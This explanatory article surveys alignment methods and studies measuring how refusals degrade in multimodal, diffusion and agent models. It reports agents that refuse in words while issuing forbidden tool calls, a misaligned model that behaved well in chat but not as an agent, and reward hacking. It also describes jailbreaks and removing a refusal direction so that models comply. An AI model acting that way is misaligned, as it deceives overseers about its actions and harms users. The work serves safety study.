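# What breaks when alignment methods are moved to new model architectures and modalities

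## The main alignment methods and what they assume about the model

AI alignment is the effort to make AI models behave as their developers and users intend, which includes following instructions, telling the truth and refusing harmful requests. Most alignment methods were developed for text chat models. A chat model reads a conversation as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and writes its reply one token at a time, each based on all the tokens before it. Researchers call models that work this way autoregressive.

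Developers have since applied these methods to models with other architectures (the way a model is built and computes its output) and other modalities (the kinds of input and output it handles, such as images, speech, video or actions on a computer). Most of what researchers know about alignment still comes from work on text. *Alignment of Diffusion Models*, a survey by Liu, Shao and colleagues (2024, revised 2026), counted alignment papers on large language models and on diffusion models, the usual design for image generators, and found that 93.5% were about language models. Much of that imbalance reflects the size of the two fields, since language models also made up 89.4% of the papers overall.

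### Training on human preferences

A pretrained language model continues text in the style of its training data, which is not the same as doing what a user asks. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) narrows this gap by training the model to get high scores from a second model that predicts human preferences. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the best-known early version in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where they used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT.

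They began by hiring about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on those. The contractors then ranked sets of four to nine model answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns a single number $r_\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ stands for its parameters. Training minimizes

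$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the answer the contractor preferred, $y_l$ is the answer the contractor ranked lower, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all the comparisons, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. The formula rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the chance that a person prefers one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores.

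The last step is reinforcement learning. The model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, the objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(y|x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]$$

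Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of prompts, and $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before reinforcement learning started. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference model, as the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over answers drawn from the model in training. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence.

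The penalty matters because a reward model is accurate only on answers similar to those it was trained on. Without the penalty, the model could learn to produce strange answers that score well but are no good, a problem known as reward hacking. Ouyang and colleagues applied the penalty at every token and optimized the penalized reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that keeps each update small.

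The method worked well in its original setting. The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many. But they agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so their judgments were a noisy signal even on text prompts that were over 96% English.

### DPO and GRPO

RLHF involves several models at once and a training loop that can be unstable. Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from a known result: for any reward function $r$, the model that best satisfies the RLHF objective is

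$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\Big)$$

where $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute that sum in practice. But the equation can also run backwards, giving the reward in terms of the model:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

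$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

Training lowers this loss by making the preferred answer more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one. Pairs that the model orders wrongly get more weight. Computing the loss for a pair requires only the probability of each answer under the model being trained and under the reference model. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF on sentiment control, summarization and dialogue.

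Reinforcement learning remained attractive for problems where a model can try many answers and check them. PPO makes this expensive, because it trains a value function alongside the main model, typically another network of similar size, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value function and compares answers with each other instead. For each prompt, the model generates a group of $G$ answers $y_1,\dots,y_G$, which earn rewards $r_1,\dots,r_G$. Each answer then gets a relative score, called its advantage:

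$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. If four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1, for instance, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages come out at +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer shares that answer's advantage.

GRPO also tracks how much training has changed the probability of each token. Write $y_{i,t}$ for the token at position $t$ of answer $i$, and $y_{i,<t}$ for the tokens before it. The probability ratio is

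$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\,|\,x,y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t}\,|\,x,y_{i,<t})}$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the version of the model that generated the answers. The objective to maximize, $\mathcal{J}(\theta)$, averages the following term over the $|y_i|$ tokens of each answer $i$, then over the $G$ answers in the group, and then over the prompts:

$$\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

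where "clip" holds the ratio between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token in a good answer earns no further credit once its probability has risen 20% above the old value. This stops a single batch of answers from pulling the model too far.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that GRPO often uses far more samples per prompt than other methods because a score relative to the group is only informative if the group is large enough to contain both better and worse answers. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 samples per prompt. Later versions of GRPO differ in their details, and some drop the KL term.

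### Written principles and safety classifiers

Human labels are slow to collect, and tens of thousands of them are hard to inspect. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human labels about harm with roughly ten written principles, the "constitution", which a language model applied.

Their procedure starts with a model trained only to be helpful. Researchers give it a prompt meant to elicit harmful behavior, such as a request for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi, and the model typically complies. They then ask the same model to criticize its answer using a principle and rewrite the answer accordingly. They can repeat this step with other randomly chosen principles. Finally, they train a pretrained model on the final rewrites using ordinary supervised learning.

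The next stage mirrors RLHF. The newly trained model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the better one according to a principle. These choices, mixed with human labels for helpfulness, are used to train a preference model (another name for a reward model), which supplies the reward for reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm. It also explained its objections, while the earlier models tended to give evasive answers.

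In January 2026, Anthropic, where Bai and colleagues developed the method, published a new and much longer constitution for its Claude models. It gives reasons for the behavior it prescribes, whereas the previous one listed standalone principles. It has 39 sections and about 34,000 tokens, according to *Constitutional adapters* (2026). Claude models use it to write training conversations and rank possible responses, so the training signal still comes from a model that reads the principles.

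Much of this training aims to make a model refuse harmful requests, and researchers have looked for the place inside the network where refusal happens. As a chat model processes text, each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activation. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, averaged these activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, and took the difference:

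$$\mathbf{d}_i^{(l)} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)} - \boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\mu}_i^{(l)}$ is the average activation for harmful instructions at layer $l$ and token position $i$, and $\boldsymbol{\nu}_i^{(l)}$ is the average for harmless ones. They computed the difference between these averages at every layer, at the formatting tokens between the user's instruction and the model's reply, and kept the vector that best controlled refusal, called the refusal direction. Subtracting an activation's component along that direction, $\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{d}}\hat{\mathbf{d}}^{\top}\mathbf{x}$ (with $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ the vector scaled to length one), made models answer harmful requests, and adding the vector made them refuse harmless ones. Both effects held across 13 open chat models.

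The single refusal direction is best thought of as a useful probe, because later work has found a more complicated structure. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal and found distinct directions for them, with safety refusals closer to one another than to refusals due to a missing capability. *Minionese* (2026) also describes work that separates a direction for harmfulness from the direction for refusal, so a model can still represent a request as harmful after an attack has suppressed its refusal.

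Developers rarely rely on the model's own refusals alone. They may add a safety classifier, a separate model that labels inputs or outputs as allowed or not. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) built one by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter text model on three quarters of 13,997 labeled prompts and responses, keeping the rest for testing. The classifier receives a conversation and a written list of harm categories, such as violence or criminal planning, and writes "safe" or "unsafe", followed by any categories violated. Because the list is part of the input, a developer can swap in a different one.

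Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained classifiers on examples that a language model generated from written rules describing restricted and permitted content. One classifier checks the user's input. Another checks the reply as it is generated, estimating at every token whether the full reply will be harmful, and stops it if the estimate crosses a threshold. In automated tests, the guarded system refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safeguards), compared with 14% without the classifiers. The classifiers increased computation by 23.7% and refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) takes a similar approach with an openly available model, and pairs each rule about harm with legitimate uses it should not block, such as journalism or legal discussion.

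### The other kinds of model

Vision-language models read images and text and answer in text. Developers usually build one by attaching an image encoder to an existing text model. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, which connects the two with a single trained matrix that converts the encoder's output into vectors of the size the text model uses for words. Current systems are more elaborate but have a similar structure. In *Xiaomi-Lens-0 Technical Report* (2026), the encoder divides an image into a grid of patches, a merging step groups neighboring patches, and a projector passes the result to the language model, which processes it together with the text tokens. The text model thus receives an image as a sequence of extra tokens that match no word in its vocabulary.

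Audio language models follow the same plan. *StepAudio 2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes one with a frozen audio encoder, a small adaptor and a large decoder that began as a text model. The developers first trained only the adaptor, then added speech tokens to the vocabulary so that the model could speak as well as listen, and trained further on a mixture of text and audio. This continued training covered 2.2 trillion tokens, so the developers did much more than attach an audio encoder to a finished chat model. An older design chains a speech recognizer, a text model and a speech synthesizer, and loses tone of voice and emotion when it converts speech to text.

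Diffusion models generate an output by refining all of it over many steps. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that gradually turns data into noise, which the model learns to reverse. Flow models learn a velocity field, a rule for which way to move a sample at each moment so that noise follows a smooth path to become data. Lai and colleagues show that the two views describe the same evolution from noise to data. Most such systems produce images, video or sound, but some produce text. *Audio-Native Speech Recognition with a Frozen Discrete-Diffusion Language Model* (2026) uses a text model that refines a whole canvas of tokens in parallel, and each position can draw on the positions before and after it.

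Mixture-of-experts models are usually still autoregressive, but their internal structure differs. For each token, a router scores many sub-networks, called "experts", and runs only the few highest-scoring ones. This gives a model many parameters without using all of them on every token. The router needs care in training. For example, training of StepAudio 2.5, a mixture-of-experts model, started with a lower learning rate for the router to limit disruption to the model's existing text skills.

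Agents are language models that can act through tool calls, which are structured commands to other software, such as running a program or sending an email. The software carries out the command and returns a result, the model reads it, and the cycle repeats, often many times. The network may be the same as in a chat model. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) trains a model to use tools in mathematics with essentially the objective given above, but without the KL term, and uses a rule-based check of the answer as the reward.

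### Five assumptions

The text methods take five things for granted. A chat model satisfies them well enough that developers seldom had to think about them.

1. The probability of an output can be computed. An autoregressive model assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it, and multiplying these together gives the exact probability of the whole answer. The KL penalty, the DPO loss and the GRPO ratio all use such probabilities. Reward models and safety classifiers do not need them from the model they judge. *How it could fail:* an image diffusion model can reach the same picture along countless paths from noise, so there is no short product to multiply out, and DPO needs a substitute for its loss.

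2. The output comes left to right from a fixed network. GRPO adjusts tokens in the order the model wrote them, and treats a change in a token's probability as the effect of a small change to one network. A streaming classifier expects the beginning of a reply before the end, and the refusal direction comes from positions just before the reply starts. *How it could fail:* a text diffusion model could settle the dangerous middle of an answer before the opening words that would have declined to give it.

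3. The judge can see what is wrong with an output. The contractors who ranked InstructGPT's answers had the prompt and the full answer in front of them, as does a model applying a constitution to text. Errors of fact may still slip past, but nothing relevant is missing from the page. *How it could fail:* a judge that reads only text could reward a fluent description of a chart that gets the numbers wrong.

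4. Harm can be read from the words. Llama Guard's categories describe kinds of statement, and the first constitutional training used written prompts and written replies. If a request is dangerous, the evidence is somewhere in the transcript. *How it could fail:* "How do I make this at home?" is an innocent question until the attached photograph shows a bomb.

5. Declining in words means not doing the thing. For a chat model the reply is the whole of the behavior, and InstructGPT's reinforcement learning ended each episode as soon as the model had answered. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and added a classifier to check whether the text was harmful anyway, but both measures look only at text. *How it could fail:* an agent could write that it will not delete the files, and issue the command that deletes them in the same turn.

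## How to measure whether a method still works after the move

A developer who moves an alignment method to a new kind of model needs to find out whether any of these assumptions has failed. The obvious measure, the refusal rate (the share of harmful requests the model declines in the new setting), is hard to interpret alone. It can fall because the new requests were less clearly harmful than the old ones, or because a picture meant to convey the request did not show it. It can also stay high because the model now refuses almost everything. A good test rules out these explanations one at a time.

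### The same request in both settings

The first step is to pose the same requests in the old and new settings, so that a change in behavior cannot come from a change in the requests. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) converts each of 972 harmful requests into 24 versions, including plain text, synthesized speech, words drawn as an image, and a generated picture accompanied by speech.

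The same design works for tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) posed each request as a plain chat message, then with tools available, then with tools and a more pressing, jailbreak-style prompt. They gave each model 384 harmful requests in this form and as many harmless ones, all set in finance, healthcare, education or law. They used twenty fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was unsafe. For example, one kind of rule flags a call if the model leaves a required approval field empty.

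Their main measure is conditioned divergence. Of the requests a model refused in chat, it is the share that led to an unsafe tool call once tools were present:

$$\Delta_m^{\mathrm{cond}} = \frac{\big|\{t \in \mathcal{T}_R : \mathrm{unsafe}_m(t)\}\big|}{|\mathcal{T}_R|}$$

Here $\mathcal{T}_R$ is the set of requests the model refused in chat, and $m$ is the version with tools (ordinary or pressing).

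Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, refused 75.3% of the 384 harmful requests in chat, or about 289. With tools and ordinary prompting, it made an unsafe call on 51.9% of the requests it had refused, or about 150. It made unsafe calls on 54.4% of all 384 requests, or about 209, so roughly 59 came from the 95 requests it had not refused in chat. The estimated chance of an unsafe call was therefore 62% for requests it had not refused in chat and only about 10 percentage points lower for those it had.

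Conditioned divergence has two weaknesses. The chat prompts never mentioned tools, while the tool prompts named specific ones, so some of the effect may come from the wording. A low divergence can also mean that a model seldom uses tools. Command R 7B had a divergence of only 9.8%, but it called a tool on 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. Reports of the measure should therefore include how often the model called a tool.

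Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured something that sounds similar but is computed differently. Their GAP metric looks at a single run with tools, and counts it if the model refuses in words and also attempts a forbidden call:

$$\mathrm{GAP}(x) = \text{T-safe}(x) \wedge \neg\,\text{TC-safe}(x)$$

A run is T-safe ("text-safe") if the model's final reply contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers planted in the tools. It is TC-safe ("tool-call-safe") if the model attempts no forbidden tool calls.

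Suppose a model refuses in chat to export patient records, but exports them without comment when it has a tool for doing so. This case counts toward conditioned divergence but not toward GAP, because the run with the tool contains no refusal. If the model instead exports the records and then writes that it cannot share patient data, the run counts toward GAP, regardless of what the model did in chat.

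A GAP rate of zero doesn't prove that a model is safe, because a model that never refuses in words also scores zero. Cartagena and Teixeira also computed the share of verbal refusals that came with a forbidden tool call. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused verbally in 266 runs and made a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Those 211 runs were only 28% of all its runs in that condition.

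### Whether the model understood the request

Converting a request into another modality can change what it means. Pan and colleagues had two models compare each generated image or video with the phrase it was meant to depict. On the first attempt, 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos passed both checks, and the most common fault was a missing object. The researchers regenerated the failures and sent the last 96 disputed cases to human reviewers. For speech and for words drawn as images, they ran recognition software and required an exact match with the original text.

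*MMAligner* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that four open vision-language models refused harmful requests about 32 percentage points less often, on average, when the request came with an image. The image versions could have caused this drop by diluting the harmful meaning, so the researchers used two outside models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3-Flash, to check whether the text and image versions of each request carried the same intent. The two models classified 97% to 99% of the pairs as having the same intent.

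This check is weaker than it looks. According to the instructions in the paper's appendix, the judges saw the text-only request and only the text of the image version, so they could not have noticed a picture that showed the wrong thing.

A second check gives better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini judged whether each model's answers to the image requests it had not refused addressed the original text request. Depending on the model, 83% to 98% of the answers did so at least partly, which is unlikely if the model had not interpreted the request correctly. The evidence is thinner for LLaVA-NeXT, where only 25% of the answers addressed the request fully and 69% did so partly, since a "partial" answer could be one that supplied related but incomplete content.

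Even when the meaning survives conversion, the model may fail to take it in. A model that cannot make out a spoken request will seem safe by accident, and the safety may vanish when developers fit a better audio encoder. Pan and colleagues therefore gave each model a separate, harmless question that asked it to describe the input. Five language models compared the description with the original text and voted on whether the model had understood. The researchers then scored only the inputs that it had:

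$$\text{C-ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{harmful and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}, \qquad \text{C-RR} = \frac{N_{\text{refused and understood}}}{N_{\text{understood}}}$$

The conditional attack success rate (C-ASR) is the share of understood requests that got a harmful answer, and the conditional refusal rate (C-RR) is the share of understood requests that the model refused. If a model understands 60 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 30 of those 60, its raw rate is 30%, but its C-ASR is 50%. When comparing two settings, it is safest to count only requests that the model understood in both, because otherwise the harder requests may be excluded from only one of them.

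Another option is to keep every request and sort the results by whether the model refused and whether it understood the request. Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, did this with 2,902 harmful queries that paired first-person video, like that from smart glasses, with a spoken question. They separately asked each model what the user intended to do and who might be harmed and how. They counted a query as understood if the model got the action right and scored at least 3 out of 5 on the harm. The table shows the share of all queries in each group for three of the nine models.

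| Model | Understood, refused | Not understood, refused | Understood, answered | Not understood, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3% | 21.7% | 9.4% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9% | 9.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Gemini-3-flash-preview | 35.1% | 7.2% | 35.6% | 22.1% |

VITA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B have similar refusal rates (26% and 23%), but most of VITA-1.5's refusals were for queries it had not understood. Such refusals may depend on surface cues, and there is little reason to expect them to hold up when the wording changes. The table also helps in choosing a repair. Most of VITA-1.5's unsafe answers went to queries it had not understood, so it probably needs better perception or knowledge of harm first. Gemini's more often went to queries whose harm it could identify. Across all nine models, understanding a query raised the refusal rate from 24.4% to 50.2%, but the models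 still failed to refuse about half the queries they understood.

When the danger in a request lies in a single cue, researchers can test directly whether a model detects it. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes a test case in which a child asks how to replace a ceiling light bulb. Only the voice reveals that step-by-step instructions would be a bad idea. If a model gives them anyway, the researchers ask it whether the speaker is a child or an adult, to see whether it missed the cue. They also give text models a written version that states that the speaker is a child, to confirm that a model can respond well once the cue is in words. Leading speech models usually passed both checks but still failed to act on the voice.

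### Harmless look-alikes and the refusal threshold

A model can do well on tests that contain only harmful requests by refusing everything. Pan and colleagues combined attack success rate (C-ASR) and refusal rate (C-RR) into a safety score, $(1-\text{C-ASR})(1+0.5\,\text{C-RR})/1.5$, and a model that refused every request would get a perfect 1. Their separate score for consistency across modalities can also be high for an unsafe model. Unified-IO2, the least safe of the 11 models they tested, was the most consistent because it did badly in every modality.

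The remedy is to add harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. OR-Bench is a collection of such requests, including one about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank. In a new modality, the harmless inputs should match the harmful ones in form as well as wording. *Omni-UBench* (2026) paired harmless content with instructions phrased like those in known multimodal jailbreaks, and Gemini-2.5-Flash, acting as a safety classifier, wrongly flagged 37% of them. The benchmark also replaced the harmful part of some inputs with meaningless filler. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 87% of these on average, so its high detection rate on the real inputs is weak evidence that it recognizes harm.

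Tests of tool use also need harmless requests as controls, partly to check the scoring rules. Cartagena and Teixeira ran 3,887 legitimate requests, and their rules flagged 3.8% of them. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2 was 14.2% because it made many unnecessary tool calls.

A refusal rate mixes together how well the model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests and how readily it refuses. By testing both kinds of request, researchers can measure these separately with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception. Applied to refusals, the theory treats each request as producing some level of apparent danger inside the model, which refuses when that level exceeds a cutoff. The levels form one bell curve for harmless requests and another, further to the right, for harmful ones. Sensitivity, $d'$, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. The threshold,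 $c$, is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

Let $H$ be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and $F$ the share of harmless ones. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(H) + z(F)\big]$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, so $z(0.5)=0$ and $z(0.84)\approx 1$. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means more refusals. Since $z$ is infinite at 0% and 100%, researchers usually add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of requests before dividing.

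*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses these measures to study what happens when a user attaches a plain white image to a text request. The study took 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless requests from OR-Bench, none of which mentioned an image. The results for one small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, are as follows.

| | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | $z(H)$ | $z(F)$ | $c$ | $d'$ |
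|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90.1% | 40.0% | 1.28 | −0.25 | −0.52 | 1.53 |
| With blank image | 96.8% | 74.1% | 1.84 | 0.64 | −1.24 | 1.20 |

The reported threshold shift is $-(c_{\text{image}} - c_{\text{text}})$, so a positive number means more refusals. Here it is about +0.73 before rounding. With the image, the model refused much more readily and became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. An evaluator who looked only at harmful requests would see refusals rise from 90.1% to 96.8% and conclude that the image had made the model safer. If $d'$ had stayed at 1.53, a threshold strict enough to refuse 74.1% of harmless requests would have refused about 98.5% of the harmful ones.

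The right repair also depends on whether the threshold or $d'$ has changed. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) tested 13 text models and found that system prompts mainly move the threshold. The average $c$ was 0.30 when the prompt told models to refuse unsafe requests, compared with 0.55 when it told them to answer directly, and $c$ was lower in all 13 models. Effects on $d'$ were smaller and less consistent. So if a move to a new modality has only shifted the threshold, changing the prompt might be enough to shift it back, but a loss of $d'$ probably calls for more training.

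The formulas for $d'$ and $c$ assume that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true. As a check, Zhang, Feng and colleagues also compared refusals within each set of requests separately, and for Qwen3-VL-2B both sets showed a clear rise. They also repeated the experiment for many of the models. The threshold shift usually changed by 0.05 or less, so +0.73 is far larger than the noise between runs. Both measures are based only on refusals, so they can't distinguish a dangerous answer to a harmful request from a safe one.

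### Test settings far from the training data

A repaired model can do well on all these measures simply because the test resembles the data used for the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) sets two conditions for a held-out test. The test should involve the same cause of failure as the training data, since a fix for one cause may do nothing for another. It should also come from a different distribution, so that a method cannot pass by memorizing the training data.

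The paper's held-out tests differ from the training data in scenario, domain or format. The test for power seeking uses games absent from training, and the test for hallucination uses a different dataset. For prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads, the test changes the format and runs the model as an agent.

The change of format is most relevant to someone moving a method between kinds of model. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that developers rely on a rarely examined assumption that good behavior learned in training will persist when the model gets a scaffold, the surrounding software that lets it act as an agent. The paper cites an experiment in which a misaligned model, after standard RLHF, behaved well in chat evaluations but not in agentic tasks. A held-out set containing only new chat prompts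 would therefore have missed the problem.

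## Keeping refusals intact when a model is given images

Developers usually build a vision-language model by attaching an image encoder to a text model that already refuses harmful requests. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested whether those refusals carry over to requests with images. They used 972 harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench, a public collection that contains each request both as text alone and as text with an image. All six models they tested refused far less often when there was an image.

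| Model | Refused as text | Refused with image | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 41.6% | 0.6% | 40.9 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 30.4% | 4.0% | 26.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 82.0% | 49.8% | 32.2 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | 76.2% | 49.3% | 27.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83.0% | 57.0% | 26.0 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 69.0% | 46.9% | 22.1 |

The two commercial models lost somewhat less than the open models' average of 31.6 points, but they still lost nearly a third of their refusals.

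The exact figures are uncertain because two of the paper's tests apparently scored refusals differently. In the first, the unmodified LLaVA-1.5 refused only about six of 972 image requests. In a later test on 772 of those requests, it refused 25.4%, or about 196. LLaVA's 41-point drop in particular may therefore be too large.

### Two causes of the loss

The loss of refusals could come from training. Developers build a vision-language model by training a text model further, mostly on ordinary questions about pictures, and this may erode its earlier safety training. The loss could also come from the image itself, whose tokens may change the model's internal state so that a harmful request no longer triggers the refusal it would trigger as text. A model that has lost its refusals needs to learn them again, but if the image is only keeping them from being triggered, correcting its effect on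 the internal state may be enough.

Pantazopoulos, Parekh and colleagues (2024), in *Learning To See But Forgetting To Follow*, compared three vision-language models with the text models they were built from to see whether refusals had weakened. They asked 40 questions about prohibited activities, with and without jailbreak text, and labeled all 1,800 replies by hand. Each vision-language model gave more harmful replies than its text model. For LLaVA-1.5, the difference was 27.5 percentage points with the jailbreak text and 6 points without it. But the vision-language models always received an image, even if only a blank one, so the results don't show whether the training or the image was responsible.

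Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, tested the same model with and without an image. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 1.9% of 1,110 malicious questions when they came as text alone, 61.5% when each came with a harmless photograph, and 56.9% when each came with a blank image. The weights were the same throughout, so forgetting alone can't explain the gap. The low rate on text also suggests that visual training left the model's text refusals mostly intact, at least for blunt questions like these. On 330 jailbreak prompts the gap was much smaller, with unsafe replies to 12.7% of prompts as text alone and 21.5% with a related photograph.

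But further training can erode refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues taught models to refuse harmful image requests, then trained them for five more rounds on 1,000 ordinary image questions. Refusals of harmful image requests fell from 67% to 44% in models given standard safety fine-tuning, and from 100% to 40% in models whose training used refusals more heavily. This is good evidence because it compares the same models on the same kind of input before and after the extra training. However, the researchers didn't repeat the extra training with text-only questions, so the images may not have caused the drop.

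The two causes may also be connected. LLaVA's visual training consists largely of helpful answers to questions about pictures, so the model could have learned to answer whenever it is given a picture. It would then still refuse harmful requests made in text alone, but not those that come with an image.

Liu and colleagues plotted the model's internal state at the last input token and found that inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate cluster from text-only inputs. They called this a representation shift. A plot can only show that the shift correlates with lost refusals. *MMAligner* went further by measuring where the model's cutoff for refusing lies.

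The measurement starts from a refusal direction, found as Arditi and colleagues found theirs, by comparing text requests the model refused with harmless ones. The researchers then took 20 harmless inputs and pushed each one's internal state along this direction until the model began to refuse. The median distance, $\tau$, marks the refusal boundary. They measured it separately for text and for images, because the two kinds of input start from different places. An input $x$ counts as inside the boundary if

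$$\delta(x) = \langle \mathbf{e}(x) - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}},\, \hat{\mathbf{d}}\rangle - \tau > 0$$

where $\mathbf{e}(x)$ is the internal state at one chosen layer, $\boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{safe}}$ is the average state for harmless inputs, and $\hat{\mathbf{d}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length one.

For Qwen2.5-VL, 92% of harmful text requests fell inside the boundary, but only 43% of the same requests did when paired with images. The share fell from 89% to 52% for Llama-3.2-Vision, and from 32% to almost zero for the two LLaVA models. The researchers also pushed harmless image inputs toward the boundary, and the models refused 68% to 92% of them. An equally large push in an unrelated direction caused refusals at most 18% of the time. So the refusal mechanism still works when there is an image, but harmful requests with images often don't trigger it.

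### Whether refusal depends on the text or the image

Two studies from 2026 disagree about how much the image matters. In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched ten vision-language models for individual neurons involved in refusal. They began with neurons whose activity differed between harmful requests the model refused and safe ones it answered. They then set each neuron to its average value on safe requests and checked whether this made refusal less likely, using 300 other neurons as a baseline. Because backup neurons can take over when the main ones are disabled, they repeated the search three times.

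They found about 88 such neurons per model, less than 0.01% of the total. Silencing them reduced refusals of openly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, across tests with no image, blank images, photographs and other pictures. The same search with harmful images and a neutral question found between zero and nine neurons per model, and silencing these changed refusals of openly harmful requests by only about one point. Even when all the harm was in the image, silencing the text neurons had the larger effect, cutting refusals by 20 points on average.

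Li and colleagues also argued that safety for text depends on about five directions inside the model, while safety for images depends on at least 50. The evidence for this is weaker. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions reduced refusals by only 5 points, and removing 50 reduced them by 6, so the method may have missed most of what produces text refusals. For images, removing the 50 chosen directions reduced refusals by 53 points, but removing 50 random ones also reduced them by 25.

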